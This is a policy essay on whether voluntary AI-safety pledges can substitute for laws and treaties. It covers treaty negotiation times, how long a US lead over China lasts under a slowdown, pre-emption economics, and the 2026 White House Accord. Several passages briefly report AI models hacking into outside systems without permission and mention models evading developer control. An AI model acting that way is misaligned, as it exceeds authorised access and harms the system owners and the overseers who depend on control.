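| Airlines' emissions target, June 2009 | ICAO goal, October 2010 | 16 | Never legally binding | – |
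| Airlines request an offset scheme, June 2013 | CORSIA, October 2016 | 40 | 51 | 91 |

Even the quickest of these agreements took more than two years to come into effect. An agreement on a new subject would probably take longer, since governments were already working on the problem in all seven cases. The table also includes only pledges that were followed by an agreement. The Montreal Protocol took twelve years if counted from DuPont's 1975 promise.

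Agreements that need no ratification can be much faster. The Kimberley Process is not a treaty, and participating states put it into effect within two months. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and about ten more weeks to get it working. An incident channel between the United States and China could be equally quick, but a limit on AI development probably could not.

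### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

A voluntary halt can be fairly short if a public body is ready to take over. By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared that this might create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

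The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines. And it called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a likely end date.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the halt with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They still advised against a few experiments altogether. The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and recommended using its conclusions as interim rules. NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. The halt had lasted seven months, and provisional rules covered the next sixteen.

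Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. It affected only some of their work, and NIH could cut off the grants of anyone who ignored the rules it eventually issued. There was also little money to be made from the technique yet, and Genentech, the first company built on it, started only in 1976. AI developers are under far greater commercial pressure, and when they called for pacing in September 2026, they set no date for a review and asked no particular agency to take over.

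The moratorium was a pledge by scientists, not companies, and it led to national rules. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received the agency's funding, and bills in Congress to cover private companies failed. Britain wrote its own rules. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty mainly about moving modified organisms between countries, came in 2000, more than 25 years after Berg's letter.

### How long a lead lasts

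As Amodei's September essay noted, democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they lead China.

A simple model shows how long such a slowdown could last. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, meaning the rival needs *L* months to reach the leader's present level. The rival keeps its usual speed, while the leader slows to a fraction *r* of that speed. After *t* months, the rival has made *t* months of progress and the leader is at *L* + *rt*, so the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A six-month lead therefore lasts 24 months if the leader advances at three-quarters of the rival's speed, 12 months at half speed, and six months if the leader stops.

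A gentle slowdown gives diplomats more time than a halt, but it postpones dangerous models by the same amount. In 24 months at three-quarters speed, the leader makes 18 months of progress, which puts it six months behind where it would have been, the same as if it had stopped for six months. If the two sides normally move at the same speed and the leader holds back until its rival catches up, the total delay always equals the original lead.

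A six-month lead provides only six months of extra time for safety research, less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

If the leader wants to keep three months of its six-month lead, it can run at three-quarters speed for only 12 months instead of 24.

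### Estimates of the American lead

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones by placing model ability and task difficulty on one scale. It then checks how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring, while the tests in DeepSeek's own report implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, since it chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

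The gap also depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that overall, this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier, while on hacking it matched one from four months earlier. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

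More recent estimates are towards the upper end of the range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible gap of up to nine months. All these comparisons use released models. American developers have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap may be different.

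The next table shows how many months various leads would last.

| Lead | Leader stops | Half the rival's speed | Three-quarters | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 | 90 |

If a developer had a six-month lead, a complete stop would end before governments could reach even the fastest of the seven older agreements, which took ten months. Slowing to half speed would leave enough time to reach three of them. Three-quarters speed would leave enough for four, though none of the four would be in force yet. At nine-tenths speed, governments could reach all seven and bring three into force.

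A lead of *L* months lasts *T* months if the leader runs at 1 − *L*/*T* of the rival's speed. A six-month lead would last the 28 months of the first ozone case if the leader ran at about 79% of the rival's speed. To make it last the 93 months of the slowest oil-spill case, the leader would have to run at about 94%, only slightly slower than the rival.

Officials also have to choose a speed without knowing the lead exactly. If they believe it is eight months, they will expect to be able to run at three-quarters speed for 32 months before the rival catches up. If the lead is really two months, the rival will catch up in eight.

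### Copying and computing power

The calculation assumes that slowing the leader does not change the rival's speed. But a rival can learn from the leader's models, for instance by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the rival moves at *v* times its usual speed, the lead lasts *L*/(*v* − *r*) months, and copying could raise or lower *v*.

| What the rival does while the leader runs at three-quarters speed | Rival's speed (*v*) | How long a six-month lead lasts |
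|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 1 | 24 months |
| Catches up faster by copying existing models | 1.25 | 12 months |
| Depends on new advances by the leader for half its progress | 0.875 | 48 months |
| Steals the leader's best model | Any | No time at all |

The second and third cases could happen one after the other. A rival might quickly copy what the leader has already released, then slow down as it runs out of new material. Distillation alone would not easily take it past the leader. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That is plausible, since American developers try to stop their models from helping with such attacks, which leaves rivals less to copy.

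Theft is a more serious problem. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is largely illusory if China can steal the models or research secrets overnight. Parrack sees this as a reason to slow down, because companies could use the time to secure their laboratories. This works only if they use the slowdown to improve security before a theft occurs.

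Parrack also argues that the real American advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then slow to about 53% of its full speed and still match the Chinese developer's pace, so it would never lose its lead.

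This makes a long slowdown look much more feasible, and the total delay no longer has to equal the lead. But the estimate depends on export controls holding and on China not pooling its computing power in one project. Parrack considers both objections. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argued in his second essay on pacing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

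The slowdowns Anthropic has promised so far would use up little of any lead. In November it said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland projects that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Amodei wants a law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay full automation by about two months.

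### Whether the steps need an order

In September, Amodei wrote that the three steps (embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments) need not come strictly in order. Events have supported this for undemanding agreements. Washington and Beijing announced their dialogue and incident channel that same month, before democracies had agreed on any limits. The White House Accord, which followed a few days later, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining the principles of a law to limit the speed of American development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

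A speed limit depends more on earlier steps. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht describes a sequence in which the industry first agrees on what counts as paced development, possibly a limit on capabilities or computing power, and then on how to check compliance. The government then removes legal barriers, makes the standard binding and eventually takes it to other countries. Washington could hardly negotiate a limit with Beijing if it had not defined one or could not enforce it at home.

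But finishing each stage before starting the next could use up the lead. Suppose democracies had a six-month lead over China and took a year to agree on a standard, while developing AI at three-quarters of China's speed. They would lose three months of their lead in that year, and the remaining three months would last another 12 at the same pace. Four of the seven older agreements took more than 12 months to negotiate. The think tank IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue now to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification. Officials could do this while American developers and legislators were still debating their own limit.

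The order also affects how Beijing interprets the plan. Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms and technology analyst, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

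Singer expects that China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, chip controls can prolong the American lead, which leaves more time to negotiate, but they also give Beijing a reason to refuse. Early technical talks might reduce Beijing's suspicion, whereas leaving China until last would probably confirm it. Evaluators should still come before any binding limit, because someone must be able to check that developers have slowed down, and a company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

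## When a pledge takes the place of public rules

A company can admit outside evaluators without a law requiring it, but legislators may then decide that no law is needed. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outsiders to check their safety controls. President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A voluntary pledge pre-empts binding rules if it prevents, delays or weakens them, whether or not the companies intended this. American lawyers also use "preemption" to describe a federal law overriding state laws, and some AI developers want such a law.

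### Promising just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how an industry can deliberately pre-empt a law. Polluting companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, the companies lobby back and the government sets a compulsory standard. The companies can foresee this, so they clean up just enough that lobbying for a law is no longer worth it to consumers.

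The table uses invented figures to apply this idea to AI safeguards. "The public" means the people who could campaign for a law requiring level 4.

| Level of safeguards | Benefit to the public | What the law would add | Expense for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Suppose a campaign costs the public 30 and always succeeds. Without a pledge, the public would campaign and end up with 100 − 30 = 70. If companies pledged level 1, the law would still add 60, so the public would campaign anyway. At level 2 the law would add only 30, no more than the campaign costs, so companies pledge level 2. They pay 40 instead of 80, and the public gets 70, the same as it would have had after a campaign. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, self-regulation that prevents a law can also benefit companies without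 making the public worse off.

Companies can promise less when a law is less likely. If the campaign had a 50% chance of success, a level 1 pledge would be enough, because the law would add 60 half the time, or 30 on average. The public would still get more from that pledge (40) than from campaigning without one (20). At a 25% chance, campaigning would not be worthwhile even if companies had promised nothing.

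The public loses if companies break the promise. If it gives up its campaign in return for a promise of level 2, but companies deliver only level 1, the public gets 40 instead of the 70 it could have had. People who benefit from safeguards but cannot campaign, such as foreigners, may lose even if companies keep their word. If foreigners value safeguards as much as the public does, the law would have given them 100 at no expense, while the pledge gives them 70.

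A pledge can also do harm if it comes after campaigners have spent their 30. They should carry on, because the law would add 30 to the pledge's 40 without any further spending. If they stop because of the pledge, they end up with 40 instead of 70.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model self-regulation and find that it saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay is particularly risky in AI because safeguards that are adequate for this year's models may be far too weak for next year's.

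Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. This is evidence that companies respond to a threat, but not that their cuts prevented a law. Not every voluntary cut has a political motive. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions another possible explanation, that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production and reducing it saves money.

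### Whether voluntary action reduces support for laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people lose interest in a law when companies act voluntarily. They ran experiments with voters, government officials, and activists they reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes and then reported how much government regulation they wanted. The paper's supporting information lists six issues.

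Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. In a 2017 working version, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. A single holdout gives campaigners a reason to ask for a law, so an industry that wants to avoid regulation needs nearly every company to sign.

A later replication found a much smaller effect. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The same research suggests the effect was so small because reading about voluntary action on neonicotinoids (pesticides that can harm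 bees) changed people's beliefs in offsetting ways. They were more likely to think companies were already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support for regulation, but they also came to hold other beliefs associated with more support.

The replication is good evidence that pledges barely change ordinary people's opinions. It has less bearing on activists and officials, who decide whether to spend money on a campaign or time on a bill. If pledges do discourage regulation, they probably do so mainly through these smaller groups.

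### The tobacco standards of 2001

In September 2001, while governments were negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control at the World Health Organization (WHO), three cigarette companies tried to pre-empt the treaty. Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco announced the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards. They promised, for example, to advertise only in publications with at least 75% adult readers and to keep billboards at least 100 metres from schools.

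The companies' purpose is unusually well documented because lawsuits in the United States forced them to release millions of internal papers. In *Project Cerberus*, Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008) used such papers to trace the plan back to 1999. The three companies wanted a worldwide voluntary code as an alternative to the treaty, and wanted to direct attention to youth smoking. They had also planned an independent body to audit compliance, the part of the plan that would have constrained them most, but they left it out of the standards they announced.

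The treaty went ahead anyway, and governments adopted it unanimously in May 2003. One reason was that negotiations were already under way when the companies announced their code. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, had decided in May 1999 to start them, and delegates had first met in October 2000, almost a year before the announcement. In the model's terms, campaigners had already done much of the work needed to get a law.

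The companies also had little credibility left. In 2000, an expert committee reporting to WHO used the companies' internal documents to show that they had worked for years to undermine WHO's tobacco programmes. Many delegations, notably from Africa, wanted a full advertising ban, and some countries already had one, so a code on billboard placement offered them nothing.

The treaty requires members to ban all tobacco advertising within five years, as far as their constitutions allow. It also requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. The constitutional exception came from governments, including those of the United States and Germany, and the voluntary standards had little influence on it.

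The United States signed the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2004 but never ratified it. The treaty remained useful because each member could still ban tobacco advertising on its own territory. A treaty to slow frontier AI development, by contrast, would achieve little if the country with the leading developers stayed out. A private pledge could therefore prevent such a treaty even if it satisfied only the US government.

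### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It calls for four layers of controls, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
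2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The passage on hacking clearly responds to that summer's incidents. Besides OpenAI's, these included four cases reported by Anthropic, in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and one disclosed by Meta.

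The White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is telling because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which makes it the federal agency best placed to punish a broken public promise.

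The signatories and the administration interpreted the accord differently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Dario Amodei also called it a start. David Sacks, whom Basu (2026) calls a Trump AI adviser in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

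The text fits both interpretations. It states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but gives no date or test for deciding when. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force, while Duball described Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more comfortable with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but said it left questions open. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño argued that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understood its benefits. More powerful models will inevitably bring more risk, so a government that responds to every advance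 with heavier regulation will end up with very harsh rules.

That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but a weaker one against compulsory audits or incident reports, which need not change every time a model improves. If risk does grow with each generation of models, the government has more reason to get the power to act before it needs it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

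### Whether the accord displaced a law

Congress seemed close to acting in early September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

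But the effort had stalled before the companies signed anything. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) found little chance of action before the midterms. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) appeared early on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar both said that no committee would act before the election. Cruz explained that the parties did not yet agree on the bill.

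The accord therefore cannot have caused the breakdown. It could have made a revival less likely, because anyone who opposed a law could now point to an alternative. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, although the Senate passed two of Warner's bills on other subjects (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Republicans had been reluctant to defy Trump on AI well before the accord, so the objection is weak evidence of the accord's influence.

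Public demand for rules also persisted. In November, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Many issues affect an election, but this is hardly what one would expect if the accord had persuaded people that the companies had the problem under control.

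Based on the model, a better explanation for the accord may be that a federal law was already unlikely, because Congress was deadlocked and Trump could veto whatever it passed. The companies could therefore satisfy the White House with a modest promise, which several of them were already partly keeping. If the new Congress makes a law more likely, the same companies may offer more.

State laws are already a more serious constraint. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The accord does not override these laws, though a federal statute could.

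### A weak law can pre-empt a stronger one

OpenAI proposed a federal AI statute in June. *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House among the existing building blocks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that the plan would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from regulating the same matters. It would also strengthen CAISI's role in testing advanced models. The whole country would get rules that now apply in only a few states. But states could no longer tighten those rules as models improved, and Congress has found it hard to pass even a first AI law.

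Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, argues that federal preemption of state laws "should be surgical" and leave child safety, consumer protection and other subjects to the states. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).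 The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thought the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law, and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. Requiring an imminent risk is a problem because a new model may pose a serious danger well before anyone can show that the danger is imminent.

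Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for. Mowshowitz is right, because once Congress knows that the company most worried about AI would accept a weak bill, few legislators will insist on a strong one. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

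### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which sets out five principles for a law and presents Anthropic's conduct as a first attempt to follow them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the principles. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

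These principles go well beyond the October draft and the accord.

| | White House Accord, September | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Federal law that overrides some state laws | Federal law |
| Outside checks | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay, report imminent dangers within 72 hours | Tests by agencies or licensed bodies, plus embedded evaluators |
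| Power to block a model | None | Only for an imminent risk above set levels of damage or casualties | Any release or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public |
| Limits on speed | None | None | A waiting period before new models do AI research, and limits on progress across the industry |

In the essay, Amodei explains how voluntary steps are supposed to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, rivals become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it.

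This kind of hiring pressure could lead more companies to adopt evaluators or risk reports, which require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to make a rival give up months of progress. The best argument against treating the accord as sufficient comes from Amodei, one of its signatories, who concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

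Anthropic's voluntary steps are a fairly undemanding test of the law Amodei wants. A developer may easily fit Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research around its other work, so Congress will not learn much from it about how badly a three-month wait would disrupt a developer's work. Embedded evaluators are a better test, because METR's staff already have roughly the access the law would require.

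The essay also narrows Anthropic's June pledge, which had included a possible temporary halt. Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he would still stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Legislators who used the essay as a template would limit the pace of AI development without providing for a halt.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation that Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a law would need many Republican votes.

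### Licensing without a law

Some lawyers think the United States already controls frontier models in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a system the administration built from executive powers. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

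A voluntary test before release is not entirely voluntary if the developer knows that the government can take its model off the market. The administration's praise for self-policing therefore describes only part of its policy. It has avoided a law that would bind everyone, including itself, but still intervenes when a particular model worries it.

One advantage of this arrangement over the accord is that officials can act quickly, and they already have. But developers cannot tell in advance what will get a model blocked, and the public cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. Even supporters of light regulation object. In the Cato Institute statement *Cato’s Londoño*, the analyst who welcomed the accord complained that the White House's unpublished testing framework overlooked the basic question of what the regulation was supposed to achieve.

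Amodei's second principle addresses this problem. It would let the government block models, but through a well-defined administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process after losing two models for nearly three weeks. The process would also help other governments, which cannot adopt or rely on an unpublished standard.

### Effects on a country's position abroad

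A government can promise other states only what it can make its companies do. If the United States agreed with China on compulsory audits, the agreement would not give it the power to punish an American developer that refused one. China already requires companies to register public generative AI services with its regulator, so it has at least some means of carrying out an agreement. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an American law first.

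Even the modest incident channel between the two countries depends on companies reporting incidents to the US government. The accord calls for companies to watch for models that break into outside systems, but it does not legally require them to tell the government about a break-in. If an American model attacked a Chinese network, the Chinese government might therefore find out before the US government did.

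A voluntary text also tends to lead to voluntary agreements. When the G7 adapted the 2023 White House commitments, for example, the result was voluntary too. The accord could spread just as easily, since no country would have to pass a law. Other governments might then treat four layers of internal and external checks as the standard and see less need for anything stricter.

A pledge that heads off domestic law can also remove an industry's reasons for wanting a treaty. AI companies that are confident of avoiding a federal law have little to fear from unregulated rivals abroad, unlike American CFC producers in 1986, so they have less reason to ask for common rules.

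Meanwhile, other legislatures are still writing rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states, foreign governments and companies broadly agree on how to oversee frontier AI but disagree on definitions and scope. Such disagreements have often blocked legislation. Without its own statute, the federal government will find it harder to persuade others to adopt American definitions, and American developers may have to follow European ones.

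One argument against a strict law is that, like an unconditional pledge, it gives away something a government could have traded. Congress could avoid this loss by making only part of the law conditional. Requirements for audits and incident reports could take effect immediately, since they protect Americans whatever China does, while limits on speed could depend on an agreement.

### Clauses that leave room for a law

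An expiry date is the simplest protection against a pledge taking the place of a law indefinitely. In the numerical example, safeguards would fall from level 2 to level 0 when the pledge lapsed. A law would then add 100 instead of 30, giving the public a strong reason to campaign again. But letting the pledge lapse is risky. If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, the public could expect 20 on average, compared with 70 if companies had kept the pledge going.

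A pledge is safer if its restraints don't end at its deadline. Companies meant to keep the 2023 White House commitments until regulations took over, which avoided a gap between the two, but the commitments set no deadline. The 1974 halt to some DNA experiments had a likely end date. An AI pledge could keep its safeguards in force until a law replaced them and also set a date by which signatories would report to Congress on what they had learned.

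Explicit support for a law helps in a different way, by lowering the cost of a campaign. If the companies' support cut that cost from 30 to 10, the public would campaign even after a level 2 pledge, because the law would still add 30. The support has to be for something specific. "Laws or regulations" may mean a strict statute or one meant mainly to stop the states from regulating, and a company can endorse the phrase while lobbying against every bill. Naming a bill, or at least the duties it must contain, would let outsiders compare the promise with the company's lobbying.

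Signatories could also agree not to cite the pledge as a reason to reject or override stricter rules. Anthropic's condition that federal law be at least as strict as the state laws it replaces is a good start, but it protects only the rules that exist when Congress votes. A better clause would let states adopt stricter rules until a federal agency had rules in force on the same danger.

The accord's remark about future laws is a weak version of one of these protections. The six companies could strengthen the accord without Trump's consent by setting a review date, publishing their auditors' findings or jointly endorsing a bill when the new Congress meets in January.

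## When a pledge fails before governments act

Governments can build on a pledge only if companies are still keeping it when a law or treaty is ready. Signatories may not do what they promised, or they may rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient. Even if they keep it, companies that never signed may take the business that signatories give up.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

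In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

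The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better. This is plausible, since OpenAI was already doing some of what it promised.

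Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits these results, because the five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21%.

Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

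Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that pledges will give officials facts they would otherwise lack.

### What public disclosures cannot show

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it secures its model weights. A point may rest only on the company's own account. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

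The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. A company that was already paying outsiders to report security flaws in 2022 gets the same credit as one that started doing so to fulfill the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done for each commitment and specify which of those actions they would not have taken without the pledge.

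Some breaches of a pledge are visible only inside the company that made it. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), where it admitted in October 2024 to several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but an outsider could hardly have discovered the missing techniques. Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

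### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By then, the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty still had not published one in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

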